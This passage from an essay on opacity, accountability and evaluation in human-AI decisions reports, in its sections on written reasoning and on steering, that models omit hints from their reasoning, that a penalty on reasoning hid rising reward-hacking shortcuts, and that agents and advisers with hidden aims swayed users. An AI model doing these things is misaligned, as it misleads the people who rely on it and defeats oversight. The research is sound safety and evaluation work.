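2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems ought to be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that people hold machines and other people to different standards for a bad reason. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they already understand how other people decide. The demand could still be justified for other reasons.

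Hill rejects the argument, and its second step looks weak even if the first is true. A machine that is no more opaque than a person may still be more opaque than it needs to be. If engineers can make a risk score clearer with little effort, a defendant has good reason to ask them to, however opaque judges are. His case is stronger because a flaw in a widely used program can affect defendants in hundreds of courts, whereas a judge's odd habits affect only the people who come before her. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

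Another reply is that people can be held to account in ways that programs can't. A lawyer can question a judge's reasoning on appeal. The judge's written reasons may not be what moved her, but they still work as a justification, because another court can check whether they support the sentence and lawyers can quote them back to her in the next case. A language model can write a justification too, but nobody can discipline it or take away its licence. The company that built it or the court that uses it has to take responsibility instead, and neither can do so sensibly without knowing something about how the program works.

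Programs have their own advantage, which supports Zerilli and colleagues' first step. An engineer can change one input and run the program again. She could enter the patient's age as 45 instead of 65, keep the same scan, and see whether the 70% changes. She could then cover the label at the edge and try again, thousands of times if necessary. Nobody can do this with the radiologist, who would remember the scan. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers to discover that position mattered, and they still couldn't tell which individuals it had influenced.

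Rerunning a program with altered inputs shows which inputs matter, but not why. Some altered inputs describe patients who couldn't exist, and the program's answers about them may mean little. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one rerun isn't enough. Outsiders can't do reruns at all if the company refuses access.

It seems better to ask different things of people and machines than to argue about a single standard. A judge can owe the defendant reasons and a right of appeal. The supplier of a risk score can owe him access for independent testing, which a judge could not give.

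### What written reasoning leaves out

Language models now often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it records how the model reached its answer. A faithful chain of reasoning would remove much of the opacity, and any reader could check it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test similar to Maier's experiment with the cords. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

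Training can make the omissions worse. During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts fell by accident on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

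| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had suppressed it in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

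This was one small run, and the model wasn't part of any product. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would have caught most of them. Suspicious passages in written reasoning are useful evidence, but their absence is much weaker evidence that nothing happened, particularly if training has rewarded clean-looking text.

A model's written reasoning may also come to show less of its work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, leaving no text of that part for anyone to read.

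### Looking inside the machine

Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by studying the numbers inside a network directly. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as they expect. This is a stronger test than asking for an explanation, and nobody can intervene so precisely in a radiologist's brain. Research of this kind extracted the chess concepts from AlphaZero that improved grandmasters' play.

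Researchers have also trained one model to answer questions in plain English about another's internal activity, although those answers need checking too. Models can sometimes describe themselves correctly. After training on examples of risky choices, models described themselves as inclined to take risks. The examples never described the pattern, so the models can't have copied the description from them, but it might reflect a habit of self-description learned in training rather than insight into their own workings.

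These methods explain parts of a model's behaviour, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large network reached even an ordinary answer. A partial explanation can leave out the part that matters. Inspecting the radiologist's classifier might reveal that it responds to the label at the edge of the scan, but couldn't yet prove that the label is the only thing it wrongly responds to.

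## Whether a hybrid system is more opaque than its parts

The radiologist and her classifier are each partly opaque, and their joint decision could be harder to trace than a decision by either of them alone. The argument that pairing compounds opacity has four premises:

1. The person and the machine are each opaque.
2. The step that joins their contributions is usually a judgement that nobody records.
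3. Each influences the other, so nobody can separate their shares in the result.
4. The accounts people give afterwards don't reveal the machine's influence.

A pair of opaque parties isn't necessarily more opaque than its members. Suppose the hospital calls back every patient whom either the radiologist or the classifier flags. The patient can then find out which of them flagged her, even if she can't find out why. Any opacity that pairing adds must come from how the two contributions combine.

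### How the contributions combine

A hospital can run a screening service without recording how the radiologist combined the classifier's output with her own judgement. It needs to file only the classifier's 70% and her decision, which don't show what she thought before she saw the figure or whether she would have called the patient back at 50%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that testing a pairing for synergy takes a fuller record than testing a program's accuracy. A hospital could start keeping that record now, though it would take extra work to save the person's answer, the machine's answer, any changes along the way and the final decision.

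Even a full record might not show how much the human and the machine each contributed to a decision. Suppose the hospital calls back anyone with at least 10 points, and the radiologist and the classifier each give a patient six. Each supplied half of the 12 points, but the patient would not have been called back without both scores, so the callback also depended entirely on each one. There is no single right answer to how much of the callback was due to the classifier.

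The human's and the machine's contributions are even harder to separate when the two respond to each other. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians whose analyses it had read. The researchers could see this in the saved exchanges, but nobody could have discovered it from the final diagnosis.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

The best evidence on whether later accounts reveal a machine's influence comes from a randomised trial published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions, such as what to measure. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The specialists used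 Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board would extend the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't said what it meant by productivity. To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
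|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

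For each analyst, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, and a fifth toss set its leaning on the final recommendation. The researchers gave the agent these leanings in hidden instructions, where they also told it to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the evidence was clearly against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when the figure would have been about 50% without any influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

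The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The result does fit how the task worked, since an agent that had persuaded an analyst to use an unfavourable measure didn't also need to argue against the service.

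Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When asked to justify these choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), nobody suspected that the researchers had set the agent's leanings, and analysts who followed it every time were as confident as the others.

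An account can leave out the agent and still be true. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare would normally give a reason for using that measure, without saying who suggested it. She may have considered the agent's argument carefully and found it convincing. The trial can't show whether analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, the board receives a report with good reasons in it, and can't tell from those reasons that a different coin toss would probably have led to the opposite choice, with equally good reasons.

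People also leave out influences when no machine is involved. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. The analysts' trial supports the premise that people's later accounts leave out a machine's influence. It doesn't show that they leave it out more than they would a person's, because the analysts might also have failed to mention a persuasive colleague.

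The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and the study used only one task, with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. However, more experienced analysts weren't reliably less affected, and agents favour some options even without being told to. In a check that KIberblick reports, an agent without the hidden instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their reports may agree because the model tends to make the same choices, and a reader could mistake this for independent confirmation.

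The British innovation charity Nesta found such habits when it had an AI agent analyse the same survey data repeatedly. When told to use the programming language R, the agent estimated effects for individuals every time, whereas in Python it estimated effects for the population. Neither approach was wrong, but the choice seems to have depended on which software packages are popular in each language rather than on the research question. In another reanalysis, the agent's modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had decided that the data broke the method's core assumptions, but the agent did not reach that conclusion in any of its runs.

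The cooperative's board might still want its analysts to use an agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) gives the comparison:

| | Without AI | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 55% | 6% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in flaws. But the analysts who worked without AI chose to, and may have been less skilled or less motivated than the rest. If the agent did cause the improvement, it made the analyses sounder but also settled questions that the board had left open.

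Following the agent did no obvious harm in this trial, because both options were defensible. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which following advice led to worse choices. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and one of these also used established persuasion techniques. These two advisers multiplied the odds of people preferring an inferior option by about five to eight. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The lower ratings suggest that some people, but not most, sensed a problem.

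People can also lose track of the work itself, and someone who can't evaluate a solution can't explain it to others. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and so finished less. The study can't show that delegation caused the errors, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate.

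### What pairing can bring into the open

A classifier gives the hospital a second answer to compare with the radiologist's, and disagreements between the two show where a mistake is likely. In the knee study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, the radiologist and the classifier disagreed, with one right and the other wrong, in 507 of 1,548 decisions. These disagreements included roughly three-quarters of the team's final errors. A hospital that sent only the disagreements to another radiologist would recheck about a third of the decisions and cover most of the mistakes. It would still miss cases in which the first radiologist and the classifier made the same mistake.

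This works only if both parties form a view. In the analysts' trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so there was no disagreement to notice.

A hospital can also write down the rule it uses to combine the answers. Even then, as the points example shows, a yes-or-no decision may not divide neatly into shares. But the patient can use the rule to find out what would have had to be different for her to stay at home, which is probably more useful to her than a percentage share.

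Using a machine can also make people state their criteria. To calculate a risk threshold for defendants, someone must first decide how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to raise a false alarm, whereas a judge can use such a ratio for her whole career without stating it. The cooperative's analysts had to turn "productivity" into a column of numbers, and their code shows which column they used. A consultant who visited a few farms and formed a good impression of the service would have left no record as definite.

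The code doesn't show who chose the measure, or that there was a reasonable alternative. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving an agent standing instructions to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know, before he signs an analysis, how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis. An agent could run them all fairly quickly, while an expert working by hand would be unlikely to have time. If nine of the 16 estimates were above the threshold and seven below, the board would learn that its decision depended on what it meant by productivity and which farms it cared about.

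### One scan under four designs

How much of a hybrid system's decision anyone can trace depends heavily on how the person and the machine work together. Suppose the radiologist, reading a scan alone, would put the chance of cancer at 30%, the classifier puts it at 70%, and the patient is called back under each of four designs.

| Design | What the file can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
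| Person first: she records her 30%, then sees the 70% and decides | Both figures and her change of mind | Why she changed it |
| Machine first: she sees the 70% before reading the scan | The 70% and her decision | What she would have thought without it |
| Free dialogue: she discusses the scan with a language model that has the classifier's result | Every message | Her unwritten thoughts, and what either would have concluded alone |
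| Fixed formula: the hospital averages their separate figures and calls back at 50% or more | Both figures and exactly how they produced the result | How each party reached its figure |

Asking for the person's answer first didn't make people more accurate in the heart-sound trial or in Everett and colleagues' trial, so a hospital interested only in accuracy might skip this step. But it makes decisions easier to trace. Analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent disagreed. Recording their first position might not have stopped them, but the board could have seen that they had switched. The record isn't perfect evidence of the machine's influence, because a radiologist may change her mind just by looking at a scan again. The hospital could check how often this happens by sometimes asking her to look again without showing her the classifier's figure.

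When the radiologist sees the classifier's figure before judging a scan, nobody can recover the radiologist's independent view of that scan. The hospital can still estimate the classifier's average influence by hiding its figure on randomly chosen scans. This is how the coin tosses revealed an influence that the analysts' own accounts had left out. But the hospital can't tell a particular patient whether the 70% changed the radiologist's conclusion about her scan.

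A dialogue leaves much more text to read than the other designs, but an investigator can see from it who first suggested each reason. The investigator can't treat the parties' later messages as independent opinions, because each party is responding to what the other said earlier. The dialogue is easier to trace if the radiologist and the model each record a view before it starts.

The fixed formula makes the joining step completely clear, but only if the radiologist reports her real estimate. If she wants to call a patient back, she can enter 60% instead of 30%. The formula also can't account for a fact such as last month's biopsy. The hospital could let her overrule the formula in such cases, but she would then need to write down her reason.

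The argument that pairing compounds opacity therefore fits the machine-first design well and free dialogue in part. It doesn't fit the fixed formula, which adds no hidden step to those inside the radiologist and the classifier. With the person-first design, a joint decision may even be easier to trace than the radiologist's decision alone, because the file shows what new information she received just before she changed her mind.

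### Whether outsiders need to know the steps

People accept many results without knowing how they were produced. A patient rarely asks how a laboratory tested her blood, because she assumes its tests are usually right. Someone might argue that she should likewise ask how reliable the radiologist and the classifier are together, not how they reached their answer.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Computational reliabilism extends this to the results of computer simulations and AI systems. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Juan Durán, applies it to human-AI teams. On their account, an outsider such as a patient or a regulator is justified in accepting a team's answer as adequate if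 and only if it comes from a reliable interaction between the person and the machine.

An interaction is reliable if it usually gives adequate answers in the kinds of case people use it for. What counts as adequate depends on the field. For predictions it mainly means accuracy, but in medicine it also includes handling uncertainty properly and making acceptable trade-offs between different mistakes. Reliability comes in degrees, and outsiders can look for three kinds of evidence:

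- **Performance.** This includes the team's accuracy, its results for different groups of patients, and how often people correct the machine's mistakes.
- **Fit with the field's standards.** The team should be predicting the right thing, such as patients' need for care instead of its cost, and someone should have tested it in the conditions where people will use it.
- **Institutions.** Users need training, and someone has to monitor results, manage software updates and be accountable for what happens.

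Synergy is part of the evidence about performance, because it indicates that neither party would have been as reliable alone. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team could beat a machine that never made a mistake, yet a team that always followed that machine would be reliable. And if a person is right 30% of the time and a machine 35%, they achieve synergy by being right 45% of the time together, but they are still wrong too often to be relied on.

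This is a good answer to the demand that a radiologist explain every step. It lets a patient rely on knowledge that the radiologist can't put into words, and it requires things that the hospital can supply, such as results and procedures.

The theory has more trouble with new conditions. Suppose the radiologist and the classifier have been right on 88 of every 100 scans for years, and the hospital then changes the labels printed at the edge of its scans. The old record still counts if the new scans are the same kind of case. But to decide whether they are, we need to know something about what the classifier responds to, and if it has been using the labels, the record could be worthless. Philosophers use the term "generality problem" for the difficulty of saying which kind of process or case a record belongs to. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán include stress tests and continued monitoring in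 their evidence. A stress test might catch the fault in advance if someone thinks of changing the labels, but monitoring would catch it only after some patients had received wrong results.

A new radiologist can also change a team's reliability. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a program that marked possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the program. A hospital that knew only the average effect on all 50 couldn't have predicted how the program would affect its best reader.

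Single cases cause a different problem. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán accept that a reliable team will sometimes be wrong, because reliability belongs to the procedure and not to each use of it. But a patient has only one scan to worry about. Suppose that out of 1,000 scans, the radiologist overrules the classifier on 100, and their final answer is right on 60 of those. On the other 900 it is right 95% of the time. The team's overall accuracy is then

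(0.95 × 900 + 0.60 × 100) / 1,000 = 91.5%

For a patient whose radiologist overruled the classifier, the relevant reliability figure is 60%, not 91.5%. She can find this out only if the hospital recorded both the radiologist's answer and the classifier's, so knowing something about the steps helps her tell which figure applies to her.

The farming cooperative is a harder test. Only 6% of the analyses made with the agent had serious flaws, so the analysts and their agents could fairly be called a reliable source of defensible estimates. The board would surely still want to know that a coin toss had largely determined what those estimates measured. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán could reply that their second kind of evidence requires a well-defined task, and that the board never supplied one. That is fair, but it means a team's reliability can justify accepting its answer only after someone has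 decided exactly what the question is.

### Who is responsible

If nobody can trace a joint decision, it is also hard to say who should answer for it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which scientists' heavy reliance on AI agents may leave nobody clearly responsible when errors or invented information cause harm. The philosopher Daniel Tigard has denied that technology creates such a gap, arguing that people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new machines.

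Institutions often close the gap by making a named person responsible. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, holds that scientists who delegate work to an agent remain responsible for how it gets done. A scientist who hands over a data analysis, for example, needs to understand which methods the agent used and whether the results can be reproduced. This rule is sensible if she has the time and skill to check the work, but otherwise it makes her responsible for something she can't control.

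The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

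In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in a case that shows both the appeal of the idea and an objection to it. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her job was to watch a car that seldom required her to intervene, which is a task people do badly, but investigators also found that she had been looking at her phone. She and Uber can both be responsible, because blaming one doesn't have to reduce the other's blame. Treating her only as a crumple zone may excuse her choice to look at the phone, and considering only that choice may excuse Uber for designing the job and supervising it poorly.

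Whether the radiologist is in a moral crumple zone depends on what she could have done. If the hospital gives her 20 seconds per scan and discourages her from overruling the classifier, her approval adds little except someone to blame. If she has enough time and authority and still ignores an obvious lump, she deserves much of the blame. With a fixed formula, more of the responsibility falls on whoever chose its weights and threshold.

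The analysts are somewhere in between. They often didn't ask the agent for the best case against its own advice, though they easily could have. But they had no way of knowing that a coin flip had set the agent's preferences. KIberblick reports that the researchers warn that a signature is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement, and advise organisations to decide which choices need such judgement and set aside time for it.

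Better records would make it easier to assign responsibility, but they could also change how people decide. If the radiologist overrules a 70% warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the file will show that she overruled it, and a lawyer will probably ask why. She might start following the classifier to protect herself, even on scans where her own view is more accurate. A hospital that wants her honest first answer could not punish her for every disagreement that turns out badly.

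## Evaluating a hybrid system when the right answer becomes known

A hospital eventually learns whether the patients it called back had cancer, and a lender learns whether its borrowers repaid. An evaluator can then count mistakes, but her assessment of a human-machine team still depends on what she compares the team with and whose outcomes she can see.

### Choosing what to compare

In the basic design, researchers measure how the person alone, the machine alone and the two together perform on the same cases. The machine is easy to test because researchers can rerun it on old scans. But a radiologist who has seen the classifier's figure can't read the scan as if she hadn't. Researchers can ask her to read the same scans twice, several weeks apart, and hope she has forgotten them. Or they can give the classifier to a random half of a group of radiologists, which avoids the memory problem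 but takes more people because radiologists differ in skill.

These differences also make it unclear who "the person alone" is. Suppose five radiologists each read the same 100 scans, and the classifier alone gets 82 right:

| Radiologist | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 76 | 80 | 84 | 90 | 80 |
| With the classifier | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 84 |

On average there is both augmentation (+4) and synergy (+2). But E does worse with the classifier, and the hospital would get the most right answers if she read every scan without it. If she doesn't have time for that and scans go to whoever is on duty, the average is the fairer baseline. A hospital that wants to compare the team with its best reader should test her again on new scans, because the top scorer in a single test was probably a little lucky.

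Measured synergy also depends on which tools the people and the machine have when they work without each other. In the inventory game run by Baek and colleagues, everyone had at least the formula's advice, so we can't tell from the game how much the formula and the language model together add to unaided judgement. Over 1,320 simulated inventory problems, one language model scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when it could see the formula's recommendation. A team that scored 0.52 on those problems would show synergy against the model alone, but not against the model with the formula.

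A sensible baseline is what the organisation would otherwise do. Where the law requires a judge to decide, a court choosing whether to buy a risk score mainly needs to know about augmentation, which is whether judges decide better with the score than without it. A shop that could let software place its orders needs to know about synergy, which is whether a planner and the software together do better than either alone, because it may be paying a planner whose changes make the orders worse.

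### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many real decisions determine which outcomes become known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes an example from a company that made small loans, which D'Amour advised as a student. When the company's program for assessing applicants would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment records, but when the program would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there was no loan to check.

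Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them reoffend. A model would also have released 600, but not quite the same ones:

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 500, of whom 70 reoffended | 100, outcome unknown |
| Model would detain | 100, of whom 20 reoffended | 300, outcome unknown |

The comparison depends on the 100 people whom the judge detained and the model would have released. If 5% of them would have reoffended, the model's total is 70 + 5 = 75, which is better than the judge's. If 25% would have, its total is 95, which is worse. The break-even rate is 20%, and the table doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower.

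An evaluator might estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If 15% of those released defendants reoffended, the model's total would be 85. But the judge may have detained people for reasons not in the records, such as a threat made in court. The detained defendants would then have reoffended at a higher rate if released, and the estimate would make the model look better than it is.

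### Narrowing the range

Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the evaluator can place the model's total only between 70 and 170. The ends of this range, which economists call bounds, are too far apart to show whether the model wins, but modest assumptions can bring them closer. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this, in which the evaluator limits how far the detained may differ from similar people who were free. If their rate could be at most a quarter higher than 15%, the model's total would be below 89 and it would win. If their rate could be up to half higher than 15%, the total might reach 92 or 93, and the result would remain uncertain. The evaluator has to defend the limit she chooses, but her readers can see what it is.

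Differences between judges can supply some of the missing facts. Contraction, the method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, starts with the people a lenient judge released. The model then marks the riskiest of them for detention until its release list is as short as a stricter judge's. Everyone left on that list was actually released, so their outcomes are known.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same differences to tighten bounds. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a second, more lenient judge sees another 1,000 defendants. The model would release 600 of these too. The lenient judge released 590 of the 600, and 76 reoffended. The other ten outcomes are unknown, so the total for the model's 600 would be between 76 and 86. Apart from chance variation, the same range should apply to the first judge's defendants. Even 86 is below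 the first judge's 90, so the model does better than the first judge even if all ten would have reoffended.

A lender can measure the missing repayment rate more directly by approving a few of the disputed applicants at random and seeing who repays, though it would lose some money. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to release people at random to test a program.

### Showing the advice at random

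A court can toss a coin to decide whether the judge sees the program's advice, while she still makes every decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is enough to measure exactly how much the advice changes the number of mistakes she makes, even though nobody can count the mistakes themselves.

Suppose the coin splits 2,000 defendants into two groups of 1,000:

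| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 760 |
| Released and reoffended | 150 | 148 |
| Released and didn't reoffend | 600 | 612 |

With advice, the judge released two fewer people who went on to reoffend and 12 more who didn't. Because a coin toss formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend if released, so she must have detained about 12 fewer of them with advice. Nobody knows how many such people she detained in either group, but the comparison doesn't require that number. Advice therefore prevented about 14 mistakes, of which two were releases and 12 were detentions.

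If detaining a harmless person is *ℓ* times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the general rule is

change in harm = (1 + *ℓ*) × change in released reoffenders − *ℓ* × change in number released

With *ℓ* = 1, that gives 2 × (−2) − 10 = −14. D'Amour points out that evaluators often already have both figures.

The researchers ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge could release someone on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history, led to a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw it in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests:

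| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases without advice | Cases with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Signature | 510 | 543 |
| Signature | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with the score from 70% to 76%. But the judge chose a signature 705 times in each half, and the advice did not significantly change the rate of mistakes.

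The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how it would have performed. The bounds depend on the unknown outcomes of people whom the score would have released and the judge did not. These people made up fewer than a tenth of cases, so the bounds are fairly close. Based on these bounds, the score alone would have required bail from more people who didn't need it than the judge did. In the half of cases where the judge received no advice, the score recommended release on a signature for 64% of people, while the judge granted it to 75%.

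This result need not conflict with the New York simulation, in which an algorithm could have cut crime without jailing more people. That study compared the algorithm with judges at the same release rate, so it tested how well each ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also tests where the county drew the line between release on a signature and bail. A score that ranks people well can still lead to bad recommendations if the line is too strict, and a county can move the line without improving any prediction.

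The verdict also depends on *ℓ*. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone with the score alone, using arrests for any new crime as the outcome. The judge was clearly better when an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a mistaken release. At lower ratios the data didn't show which was better, and the score wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The comparison is therefore inconclusive for someone who thinks a missed reoffender is much the worse mistake, as in the estimates Chouldechova cites.

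The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case from the facts behind the score. It was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of 2026, but researchers could test one of those on the same court records without running another trial, since a program can decide old cases at any time.

This result comes from only one county and about 40% of the cases in the trial. If the judge learned from the scores shown in half of the cases and decided the other half differently as a result, the measured effect would be too small. The researchers assume that this didn't happen, and an earlier analysis supports that assumption. They also count bail as correct for anyone who would have offended after signing, even if he would have paid the bail and offended anyway. Still, the result fits the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review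 of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How much of the possible gain people achieve

To find out why advice failed to help, many researchers check for "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This standard depends on hindsight. A doctor who follows advice from a source that is right 95% of the time has made a sensible choice even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

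Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge reliance against an imaginary rational decision-maker instead of using hindsight. She sees the case and both answers, and knows how often each party is right in similar cases. She doesn't know the outcome, whereas Ferrario's ideal chooser always knows who is right.

Suppose the radiologist and the classifier disagree about 100 scans, 50 blurred and 50 sharp. The radiologist is right on 80% of the blurred scans, and the classifier is right on 80% of the sharp ones. She follows the classifier on 60 scans, 35 sharp and 25 blurred.

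| Strategy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the same party | 50 |
| What the radiologist does | 56 |
| Best choice of 60 scans on which to follow the classifier | 74 |
| Rational decision-maker | 80 |

Always following one party is the baseline, and the rational decision-maker sets the benchmark, so the most that judgement could add is 30 right answers. The radiologist adds six of them, which is synergy. The other 24 are lost in two ways:

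- **Reliance loss** is 80 − 74 = 6. She follows the classifier on 60 scans when 50 would be best, and even a perfect choice of 60 would cost her six right answers.
- **Discrimination loss** is 74 − 56 = 18. She follows the classifier on too many blurred scans and too few sharp ones.

If a hospital knew only that she followed the classifier too often, it might warn her to trust the classifier less, which could recover at most six answers. Teaching her which scans the classifier reads badly could recover 18.

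Guo and colleagues applied this to the law school admission test questions from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and others. People had followed the AI more often than was best, which Bansal's team suspected was why explanations didn't help. But the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce it. The human-AI teams had achieved synergy, but only a small part of what was possible.

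In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker gained little from combining their judgements. The participants could therefore hardly have shown synergy, however well they used the AI's advice, and the researchers could have found this out before testing any advice. The form of the question can also affect how well a team appears to perform. In an experiment on predicting rearrests, people did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

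The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, because past data can't show how often the AI is right about cases like the current one. Guo and colleagues mainly used a version that treats the recorded answers as if the decision-maker had known them in advance, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, which understates what is achievable. The method also requires recording the person's own answer before she sees the AI's advice.

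### What a count of mistakes leaves out

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one way of using the classifier misses two cancers and calls back 60 healthy women, while another misses five and calls back 30. The second makes 35 mistakes instead of 62. But if missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as a needless callback, the first is better, because it finds three more cancers with 30 more needless callbacks.

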